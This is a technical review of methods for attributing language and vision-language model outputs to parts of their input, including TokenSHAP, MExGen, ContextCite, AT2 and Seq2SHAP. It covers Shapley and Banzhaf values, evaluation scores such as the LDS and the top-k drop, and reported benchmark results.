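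CAGE's largest reported improvement in explanation quality is 134%. Walker and Ewetz tested it on tasks that need several steps of retrieval or reasoning. To save computation, they mostly worked with sentences instead of tokens. When CAGE works with sentences, it gives the same result as the ordinary method for a one-sentence response.

The graph also loses information. Passages that made the response less likely get a score of zero, because negative influences tend to cancel or flip signs as they pass through the graph. Because every row sums to 1, a token that any prompt would have produced distributes as much credit as "56" does. CAGE is good for tracing where a conclusion came from, but its scores don't measure how much the prompt mattered overall.

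### Similarity to a new response

A model that returns only text needs a different kind of score. The tool masks part of the prompt, has the model write a new response $r(x_S)$, and compares it with the original:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{sim}\bigl(r(x_S),\, y\bigr)$$

In TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) measure similarity by the words that two responses share, giving less weight to common words. Each response becomes a list of word weights, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for identical responses and 0 for responses that share no words.

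A similarity score based on shared words can be misleading. When all words have equal weight, the wrong answer "The winner was Marie Curie" scores 0.55 against "The winner was Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", while the correct answer "Röntgen" scores 0.41. Giving common words less weight helps, but the score still doesn't account for paraphrases. Naudot and colleagues instead use a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

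Despite its name, TokenSHAP does not compute Shapley values. For each token, it takes the average similarity of the sampled coalitions that include the token, subtracts the average for those that leave it out, and then normalises these differences. Its smallest sample contains only the coalitions that leave out exactly one token. In the loan example, these have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so the differences are 0.35 for missed payments, 0.05 for debt and −0.4 for the postcode. The postcode's score is the furthest from zero, although the postcode has no effect on the prediction. If the sample includes every coalition, the differences are Banzhaf values, which match the Shapley values in this example only because the features interact at most in pairs.

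The main test of TokenSHAP is weak too. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may be due to chance or the test's setup.

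The SHAP library also has a text-only mode, in which the model writes a new summary and a second model uses it to estimate the log-odds of the original summary's tokens. In SHAP's example, the summary of a rugby article begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman". With the model's own log-odds, the passages most responsible for "New" describe the chairman's election. In text-only mode, the top passage is about players who joined a French club, and the election comes second. Both explanations are for the same token from the same model, though this is only one example. The text-only run took 34 seconds, compared with 19 using the model's own log-odds.

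### When responses are random

MExGen's tests used greedy decoding, so a coalition's similarity score never varied between runs. Horovicz and Goldshmidt generate one response per coalition and warn that scores may vary slightly between runs. They attribute this to the random choice of coalitions, but random decoding adds a second source of noise because it makes each coalition's similarity score vary too.

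Naudot and colleagues worked out which Shapley properties still hold when the exact formula is used with a new response every time a coalition's value is needed. Efficiency fails. When all the players' values are added up, each intermediate coalition appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign. These terms cancel if the coalition has one fixed value, but two separate responses usually have different scores, which leaves a remainder.

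Symmetry and the dummy property hold only in a weak form. A passage that never changes any observed score gets zero. But when responses are random, even a useless passage will usually appear to change some scores, so this guarantee rarely applies to a single run, and the passage gets zero only on average.

Storing one response per coalition and reusing it restores all three properties, because the game then has fixed values. It also reduces the number of responses the exact formula needs for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the properties then hold for one random version of the game, and another set of stored responses would give different Shapley values. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing responses can make the model seem less random than it is.

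They also note that averaging several responses per coalition doesn't restore efficiency. That holds for any finite number, but the remainder shrinks as the number grows, so the defect is fairly minor. Permutation sampling mostly avoids the problem even without a store, because each response is the "after" for one player and the "before" for the next.

### Changes in the whole distribution

The log-probability score ignores the tokens that the model could have written instead. A distribution score includes them by comparing the full next-token distributions at each position:

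$$v(S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{dist}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid x_S, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

If the distance is KL divergence, this is FastSHAP-KL's value function applied at every position, without the surrogate.

KL divergence treats all tokens as equally different. If 0.8 of the probability moves from "physicist" to "scientist", the divergence is the same as if it had moved to an equally improbable "banana". *GiLOT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses optimal transport, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance between the tokens and finds the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If the distance from "physicist" is 0.1 to "scientist" and 1 to "banana", the totals for the two moves are 0.08 and 0.8.

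A distribution score doesn't show whether a passage made the generated text more or less likely. A misleading passage that made "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" less likely would get a negative log-probability contribution. But hiding the passage still changes the distribution, so it would usually get a positive distribution score.

| Score | Access needed | Cost per coalition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
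| Log-probability | Probability of a given text | One pass | How strongly does this passage support the response? |
| Similarity | Text only | One new response, plus the comparison | How different would the response be without this passage? |
| Distribution | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One pass, plus the comparison | How much does this passage affect what the model might write at each step? |

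Because training an explainer can require millions of coalition values, the log-probability is the natural target for any model that provides it. It is quick to compute and has no decoding noise.

### MExGen's comparison of scores

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compares the log-probability with five text-only scores. Three are embedding similarity, BERTScore, which matches individual tokens by their embeddings, and a score for whether each response implies the other. The other two use a summarisation model to estimate how probable the original response is, given the new one.

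For DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the text-only scores mostly agreed on which parts of a news article mattered, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with the log-probability were only 0.43 to 0.58. For Flan-T5-Large answering questions, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.89 among the text-only scores and 0.44 to 0.47 with the log-probability. Agreement among text-only scores is therefore poor evidence that they match the log-probability.

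The researchers then deleted the top-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. The log-probability ranking did well whichever score they used to measure the fall, so they recommend it when log probabilities are available. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore came closest to reproducing the log-probability results.

They also compared ways of turning scores into explanations. C-LIME fits a linear model to the scores of prompts with only a few parts missing. L-SHAP averages a part's marginal contributions over coalitions in which only neighbouring parts are missing. Leave-one-out deletes one part at a time. The baseline is the SHAP library's standard algorithm for text. The figures are areas under the deletion curves. Higher is better, but figures can only be compared within a row.

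| Data | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
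| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen's three methods did best in seven of the eight rows, though one of them, leave-one-out, did nearly as well as the other two. The test probably favours all three, because it deletes at most about a fifth of the text and they concentrate on prompts with little text missing. The SHAP library's algorithm hides larger parts at once, which the researchers suggest may be why it catches up in some cases as more text is deleted. These results don't show which method is closest to the true Shapley values.

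Asking the model which parts mattered worked less well. On XSUM, Granite 3.3's own rankings scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME with log-probabilities. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, whose rankings scored 10.5 on XSUM and 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME with a text-only score.

People preferred highlighting based on a different score from the one that did best in the automated tests. The researchers showed DistilBART's summaries and the highlighted articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. When asked which highlighting better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the version based on BERTScore and 35% chose the one based on log-probability. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose the BERTScore version and 31% the log-probability version.

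The researchers infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study can't really support this, because participants couldn't see what the model had relied on and could judge only whether the highlighted text looked relevant to the summary. A score based on meaning may just produce more plausible highlights. The automated tests are better evidence about the model, though the study is useful for deciding what to show people.

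### Averaging over every possible replacement

All these scores still depend on how the tool removes part of the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, proposed a way to avoid that choice in May 2026. For prompt token $i$, their score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ unknown, $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in its place, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of the response over all replacements, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. The language model supplies these weights through Bayes' rule, from its probabilities for the replacement and for the text that follows it.

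Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response is "Paris", which has probability 0.95. If "France" has weight 0.1 and the other replacements give "Paris" an average probability of 0.01, the denominator is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.104$. The score for "France" is then $\log(0.95/0.104)$, or about 2.2.

This method resembles the conditional average but doesn't use a masking surrogate. It requires token probabilities and a lot of computation. Evaluating the formula directly takes a million passes for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on eight models but only seven prompts.

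The score $A_i$ also can't exceed $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$, because the original token is one of the replacements. This limit is close to zero when the rest of the prompt makes the token obvious. If a prompt mentions France several times, each mention may score almost nothing, even though the response depends on them. Shapley values would share the credit among the mentions, because they include each mention's effect when all the others are hidden. But averaging over every replacement for just two hidden tokens would involve 2.5 billion combinations, so a Shapley version would have to sample them.

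## AT2: a learned attribution method that works on generated text

A tool usually needs dozens or hundreds of model runs to explain each new response, whichever score it uses. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), published by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry in April 2025, needs those runs only during training. It shows that amortisation can work for free text, at least for scores that aren't Shapley values. AT2 builds on ContextCite, which fits a separate linear rule to each response.

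### One linear rule per response

ContextCite scores the original response with random sentences of the context deleted. It keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, and it converts the response's probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear rule better. After repeating this $n$ times with coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and log-odds $g(S_j)$, it chooses a constant $b$ and one weight $w_i$ per sentence to minimise

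$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(g(S_j) - b - \sum_{i \in S_j} w_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The weights are the scores. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most of them to exactly zero, so ContextCite can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. On news summaries and search questions, they found that removing a sentence rarely changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, so few sentences mattered much.

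With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. It can also help find malicious instructions hidden in a document. The injected text got the highest score more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples.

Duplicated information is hard to attribute. If five sentences state the same fact, the response changes only when all five are removed, which happens in one run out of 32 on average. About 36% of the time, none of the 32 runs removes all five, so the data used for the fit contain no evidence that the fact matters.

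A more flexible rule can represent such cases. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, replace the linear rule with decision trees that predict a coalition's value from which players are present. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly and then estimates a correction from the trees' prediction errors. By linearity,

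$$\phi(v) = \phi(\hat v) + \phi(v - \hat v)$$

where $\hat v$ is the trees' approximation of the game $v$. The correction makes the result exact once the sample includes every coalition. ProxySHAP is mainly for interactions, the effects that groups of players have beyond their separate contributions. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower error than the previous best methods with both small and large numbers of model runs. But like ContextCite, it starts again for each new input.

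### Two ways to test the scores

ContextCite and AT2 don't estimate Shapley values, so exact Shapley values can't serve as a reference for testing them. The two methods are instead tested by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the response's probability changes.

The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring players and measures the fall in the response's log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without its top } k \text{ players})$$

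A larger drop means the method found more influential text. For $k = 1$, leave-one-out gives the best possible result because it measures this drop for every player.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The evaluator draws random coalitions and adds up the scores of the players in each one. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response, so an LDS of 1 means that the sums put the coalitions in the right order.

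*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports both measures for Llama 3 8B. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.83, against 0.82 for AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out. AttriBoT's top-1 drop was higher than ContextCite's (49.9 against 47.5), but its top-5 drop was lower (96.3 against 103.0). According to the paper, both measures tend to favour methods based on leave-one-out.

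### From one response to any response

AT2 replaces ContextCite's separate weights for each response with a formula that works for any response. The formula's inputs are attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Each attention layer has several heads, and at every position each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far. Some heads put most of their weight on text that is clearly relevant to the next token, and others on text that isn't. AT2 therefore learns how much to rely on each head instead of averaging them all.

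Let $\alpha^{\ell h}_{t,u}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $u$ when the model generates response token $t$. AT2's score for source $s_i$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u \in s_i} \alpha^{\ell h}_{t,u}$$

AT2 learns only the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

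AT2 doesn't need a list of possible answers, because the response affects the scores through the attention weights it produces. The coefficients are the same for every response, and the number of sources and the length of the response can vary.

Suppose the model in the Nobel example has only two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0.1. These made-up attention weights are averages over each response's tokens.

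| Response | Head 1, passage 1 | Head 1, passage 4 | Head 2, passage 1 | Head 2, passage 4 | Score, passage 1 | Score, passage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| "Ernest Lawrence" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Most of the credit moves to passage 4 when the answer changes, as it should. But passage 1 still gets a lot of credit for "Ernest Lawrence", partly because the model computes the attention for the first token before it has chosen that token. The attention weights at that position are therefore the same for "Wilhelm" and "Ernest".

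A one-token answer is predicted from a single position, so AT2 gives the same scores whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If those are the only possible answers, a passage that raises the log-odds of one lowers the log-odds of the other by the same amount, so the scores must be wrong for at least one of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the cause: attention contributes to the model's whole next-token distribution rather than to the token it picks. The problem matters less for longer responses, and less for explaining what the model wrote than for explaining why it didn't write something else.

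### Training on random ablations

An ablation is a model run with some sources hidden. AT2 is trained on 2,000 prompts with the model's own responses and 32 ablations of each. In each ablation, every prompt token that counts as a source is hidden with probability 1/2. AT2 hides tokens by blocking attention to them rather than deleting text as ContextCite does, so the remaining text keeps its position.

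For each ablation, AT2 adds up the scores of the visible tokens and compares the total with the log-odds of one sentence of the response. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between the two across an example's 32 ablations, averaged over examples. The coefficients start out equal, so AT2 initially averages all the heads.

Thirty-two runs provide very little information about any single prompt with hundreds of tokens. But all the prompts share the same thousand or so coefficients, so a lot of the noise averages out, much as it does when an explainer is trained on rough Shapley estimates.

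The ablations take about 64,000 forward passes in total. Fitting a new linear rule takes 32 to 256 passes per response, so AT2 uses fewer passes overall after roughly 2,000 responses if each fit takes 32 passes, or 250 if each takes 256. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the training responses and fit the coefficients.

### Results on prompts and on reasoning

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini to see how well it attributes responses to the prompt. They used 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN/Daily Mail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They trained one version of AT2 on each dataset and another on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions. The baselines were average attention, gradients, and separate linear fits like ContextCite's with up to 256 ablations.

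AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on the top-5 drop and the LDS. It did about as well as separate linear fits that used many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The general version did about as well as the versions trained on each dataset, so a user doesn't need training examples that closely match the intended task. AT2 also worked on whole sentences, though it was trained only on individual tokens.

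On an A100 graphics card, computing the scores took less than half as long as one forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B. That time includes recomputing the attention weights, which popular software such as FlashAttention doesn't store.

A second set of tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The sources include this reasoning, so AT2 can estimate which steps influenced the answer. The test questions came from DROP, which requires reasoning about a passage, and from an international opinion survey. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients and was comparable to the separate fits. A high score for a piece of written reasoning means that the answer depends on it, but doesn't show where that reasoning came from.

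The researchers also used AT2 to remove distracting text. Each HotpotQA question comes with two passages needed for the answer and several irrelevant ones. They had the model answer once, kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with separate fits on 32 ablations, and the scoring took less time than a single pass. AT2 had been trained on other HotpotQA questions, which may have helped. Pruning helps when the model found the right passages but misinterpreted them because of the distractors, but it can't fix an answer that relied on the wrong passages.

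### The same idea for images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied AT2's approach to regions of an image. Their system, vStream, shows which regions a vision-language model is relying on while it reasons. Like AT2, it uses one coefficient per head, 2,000 training examples and 32 ablations of each. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. These are average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on five kinds of task:

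| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (traces relevance back through the layers) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM (uses the model's internal activations) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

vStream is about as accurate as the best slower methods and roughly 80 to 100 times faster than them. Compared with average attention, which uses the same information, its LDS is far higher, so most of the benefit comes from learning which heads to trust.

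Random scores get an LDS of 0.31 rather than zero, probably because they are all positive and so correctly predict that a response is usually more likely when more of the image is visible. An LDS of 0.40 is therefore only a little better than chance here.

Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with a deeper network, but it was no more accurate. This suggests that the limit on accuracy comes from the attention weights rather than from the simple way of combining them.

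### How the scores relate to Banzhaf and Shapley values

ContextCite and AT2 both keep each source with probability 1/2, which makes every coalition equally likely. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ordinary least squares fit to all coalitions, with equal weights, gives exactly the Banzhaf values. The presence of one source is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so each coefficient is the average value of the coalitions with that source minus the average value of those without it, which is the source's Banzhaf value.

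ContextCite's scores are thus rough estimates of the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, shrunk towards zero by the penalty. KernelSHAP's regression instead uses the Shapley kernel's weights and the efficiency constraint. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the Banzhaf regression has no such constraint and that its constant term absorbs the difference.

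AT2 maximises a correlation instead of minimising squared error, but its target is closely related. Let $\beta$ be the vector of an example's Banzhaf values, $\tau$ the vector of AT2's scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the log-odds over all coalitions. The covariance between the log-odds and the presence of source $i$ is $\beta_i/4$, and the variance of the summed scores is $\lVert\tau\rVert^2/4$. The correlation over all coalitions is therefore

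$$\frac{\tau \cdot \beta}{2\,\lVert\tau\rVert\,\sigma} = \frac{\lVert\beta\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\cos(\tau, \beta)$$

Only the cosine depends on the scores, and it is highest when they are proportional to the Banzhaf values. AT2 therefore learns the relative sizes of the Banzhaf values, as far as attention weights can predict them. It doesn't learn their scale, because doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor in front of the cosine is largest when the sources don't interact, so examples without interactions have more influence on training.

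Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ a lot when information is duplicated. Suppose passage A raises the log-probability of a response by 1. Five other passages all contain the same second fact, which raises it by another 1 if at least one of the five is present. The last column is the LDS over all 64 coalitions of the six passages.

| Scores | Passage A | Each duplicate | Total | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
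| Shapley | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

The Shapley values divide the second fact's full contribution among the duplicates. The Banzhaf values give the duplicates together less than a third of it, because a duplicate matters only when the other four are missing, which is true of one coalition in 16. Leave-one-out gives them nothing but still has the highest LDS, because a random coalition nearly always contains at least one duplicate. A high LDS therefore isn't evidence that scores are close to Shapley values.

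### What AT2 gives up

AT2's scores don't satisfy efficiency, meaning they don't add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty prompts. One could compute those two values with two extra passes and rescale the scores to the right total, but the division between sources would still be wrong wherever Banzhaf and Shapley values differ. As the training set grows, the scores don't converge to either kind of value, but to the best prediction that a weighted sum of attention weights can make. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that such a sum can't fully represent interactions between tokens.

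The method also requires access to attention weights, which rules out proprietary models that return only text or token probabilities. Some newer open models use linear attention in many of their layers, which doesn't produce these weights, so only the remaining layers can supply features. Each coefficient belongs to a particular head, so every new model needs its own training run.

Attention may also show only what is relevant to the question, rather than what influenced a particular answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts AT2 to language models that pick from a list of options without writing text. It learns to predict leave-one-out effects from attention weights, and was better than AT2 at finding the evidence that human annotators had marked in 3,279 questions. Most of the improvement came from adding attention from positions just before the last one in the prompt.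 This test doesn't show that AT2 is worse at its own task, because the marked evidence may not have influenced the model.

Cheng and colleagues also added a correct or incorrect answer to questions about financial reports and asked the model to judge it. Jevidence found the marked evidence about as well in both cases, while leave-one-out did much worse when the proposed answer was wrong. AT2 and other attention-based methods were generally less sensitive to the change than methods that remove text. That stability helps in finding the right evidence, but a user who wants to know why a model made a mistake needs scores that change when the model relies on different text.

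## Seq2SHAP: a learned Shapley explainer for vision-language models

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues published Seq2SHAP in November 2026. It adapts FastSHAP to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write their answers token by token. Unlike AT2, it estimates Shapley values, but the researchers have tested it only on one-word answers ("yes" or "no", or "true" or "false"), while AT2 works on free text.

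Seq2SHAP is meant to detect answers that ignore the image. One dataset, VLind-Bench-LP, pairs statements with pictures that contradict common sense, and the model has to judge each statement by the picture alone. For the statement "Drones were not used in the Revolutionary War", the correct answer is "false". Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the tests, answered "true" with near certainty.

### The game

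The players are the tokens of the question or statement and the regions of the image. Seq2SHAP groups neighbouring patches into roughly 16 regions, which keeps the games small. In one set of 32 examples, the games had about 25 players on average. The instruction to answer "true" or "false" stays visible in every coalition. Seq2SHAP hides a player by blocking attention to its tokens.

A coalition's value measures how far it moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image:

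$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\varnothing}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over the allowed answers when it gets only the text, $p_S$ is the distribution with coalition $S$ visible, and $p_\varnothing$ is the distribution with every player hidden. The value is positive if the coalition brings the model closer to its text-only answer and negative if it moves the model further away.

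With the statement and the picture as the only two players, made-up probabilities for the drone example could look like this:

| Visible | Probability of "true" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Statement | 0.9 | 0.368 |
| Picture | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | −0.778 |

The picture's Shapley value is −0.573 and the statement's is −0.205. The statement's value is negative even though, on its own, it moves the model's answer towards "true". This is because the picture can change the answer only when the statement is also present, and the Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between the two. If adding the picture had left the model's output at 0.9, the statement would get 0.368 and the picture zero.

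These scores show whether each player moves the model towards or away from the text-only answer, not how strongly it supports the answer the model gave. The game resembles the one in FastSHAP-KL, but uses the text-only answer as the reference instead of the answer to the full input.

Blocking attention to the image seems a good way to remove it here. On 100 questions, hiding the whole image this way gave a divergence of 0.37 from the model's answer when it was given only the text. Five alternatives, including black patches and blurring, gave divergences between 1.38 and 3.27.

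Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues summarise each explanation in one number, LPB (language prior bias):

$$\mathrm{LPB} = \bar\phi_{\text{text}} - \bigl[\ln(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_{\text{image}}}) - \ln 2\bigr]$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{text}}$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{image}}$ are the average Shapley values of the text players and the image players. With eight text players and 16 image regions, LPB in the drone example is −0.04 when the model uses the picture and 0.05 when it doesn't.

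Across nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time. This is partly guaranteed by the benchmark's design, because there are only two possible answers and the model's text-only answer is usually wrong, so moving away from it usually means moving towards the right one. On two datasets of ordinary photographs, the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 63% to 64%. The divergence between the model's answers with and without the image might predict errors about as well without requiring Shapley values, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

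### From hidden states to scores

The explainer works in five steps:

1. The vision-language model processes the image and the prompt. Halfway through its layers (layer 18 of 36 for Qwen3-VL-8B), Seq2SHAP copies each token's hidden state, the vector that represents the token in context.
2. It appends the same number to every vector: $\kappa = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_D)$, where $p_D$ is the answer distribution for the full input. This indicates how large the scores should be.
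3. Six small transformer layers exchange information between the tokens.
4. One linear layer, shared by all tokens, converts each vector into a score. Seq2SHAP averages the scores within each image region.
5. FastSHAP's efficiency correction shifts all the scores so that they have the right total.

The shared layer lets the explainer handle inputs of any length, as in Yang and colleagues' explainer for reviews. The six transformer layers combine information from the image and the question. This matters because the image comes before the question in the prompt, and a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the image vectors initially contain nothing about the question.

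The training labels are KernelSHAP estimates, each computed from 512 stored coalitions in complementary pairs. One part of the loss uses cosine similarity to compare the predicted and stored values. It treats text and image tokens separately because image tokens often outnumber text tokens and would otherwise dominate the loss. The other part compares the LPB that the predicted and stored values produce.

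Stochastic amortization instead uses a squared error, under which unbiased label noise averages out. A cosine loss effectively rescales every noisy label to the same length before averaging, which can shift the average direction. The shift is probably small here, because 512 coalitions are about 20 per player.

### Speed and accuracy

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared LPB scores from Seq2SHAP with those from KernelSHAP at 1,500 coalitions. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, with 84 examples from VLind-Bench-LP and 64 from POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in photographs.

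| Method | LPB correlation, VLind-Bench-LP | LPB correlation, POPE | Model runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2SHAP | 0.9914 | 0.9887 | 2 | 0.13 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.9955 | 0.9940 | 200 | 3.30 |
| KernelSHAP, 850 coalitions | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 850 | 13.42 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 coalitions | Reference | Reference | 1,500 | 23.37 |

Seq2SHAP is 187 times faster than the reference on average over five questions. The efficiency correction needs a run with every player hidden, which the count of two model runs seems to omit, but one more run would hardly change the comparison.

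KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions is slower than Seq2SHAP but more accurate on both datasets. On POPE, its scores leave 1.2% of the variance in the reference unexplained, compared with 2.2% for Seq2SHAP. This share is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so KernelSHAP would probably match Seq2SHAP's accuracy with about 110. That would take around 1.8 seconds, about 14 times as long as Seq2SHAP.

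The advantage is smaller than in the earlier image experiments, where the games had 196 players and ViT Shapley matched tens of thousands of KernelSHAP evaluations. With 25 players, KernelSHAP converges quickly, so a learned explainer can improve on it only a little. Seq2SHAP's LPB scores are probably less accurate than those from its training labels, since the labels use 512 coalitions and 200 are enough to give a higher correlation than Seq2SHAP's. In Covert and colleagues' image experiments, the explainer was more accurate than its labels.

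POPE is the fairer of the two tests because the researchers kept it out of training altogether, whereas they used the 84 VLind-Bench-LP examples to choose the best version of the explainer during training. POPE's photographs do come from the same collection as most of the training images, but no photograph appears in both sets.

### Accuracy for individual tokens

The LPB correlations are weak evidence that Seq2SHAP gives the right score to each word or image region. LPB depends on only two averages, and the loss directly penalizes errors in it. The explainer also receives $\kappa$ as an input, and the efficiency correction fixes the total. Even an explainer that gave every player in an example the same score might achieve a high correlation, because the total varies so much between examples.

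The appendices do not report how well Seq2SHAP's token scores correlate with KernelSHAP's. The only numerical check of individual scores is whether they satisfy the Shapley properties, on 32 examples with 802 players in total.

To test the dummy property, the researchers looked for players that always changed the value by less than 10% of the game's total in the coalitions tested, and found 22. Seq2SHAP's scores for these players averaged 0.28 of the standard deviation of scores within an example, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.29. The players' true values may not be exactly zero, so part of each average may not be error.

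The symmetry test used 239 pairs of players with nearly the same effects. Within these pairs, Seq2SHAP's scores differed by 0.24 standard deviations on average and KernelSHAP's by 0.40. Seq2SHAP may be less noisy, but an explainer that gave every player the same score would pass this test perfectly, so Seq2SHAP may also be too smooth, giving similar scores to players that merely look alike.

These results are encouraging but leave the main question open. Comparing the two methods' scores player by player would answer it, and the researchers already have KernelSHAP values for the 148 test examples.

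### What training costs

The training set contains 9,000 questions about ordinary photographs and about 758 examples from VLind-Bench-LP. Computing the labels with 512 coalitions per example takes about 5.0 million model runs. The same number of runs would produce about 3,300 KernelSHAP explanations with 1,500 coalitions each, or 25,000 with 200 each. At the speed in the table, computing the labels takes about 22 hours on one graphics card, not counting the time to train the explainer.

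The runs are this quick partly because the researchers shrink each image to at most 160 pixels on its longer side. With full-size images, the runs would be slower, and the explainer would probably need more players to show small details.

The paper says that storing the labels takes about 90 times fewer model runs than training online as FastSHAP does. Its formula gives about 250 times fewer, because training makes 250 passes over the data and online training would use 512 new coalitions per example on each pass. But online training wouldn't need 512. With 32 per example, as FastSHAP used on some tabular datasets, the saving would be about 16-fold.

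The paper's most demanding use of the explainer is a search for better prompts. For each of 374 examples that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, another language model proposed instructions to put before the question, and the search kept the one with the lowest LPB. This corrected 113 answers, compared with seven for a fixed neutral instruction. The search didn't include examples the model already got right, so its effect on those is unknown.

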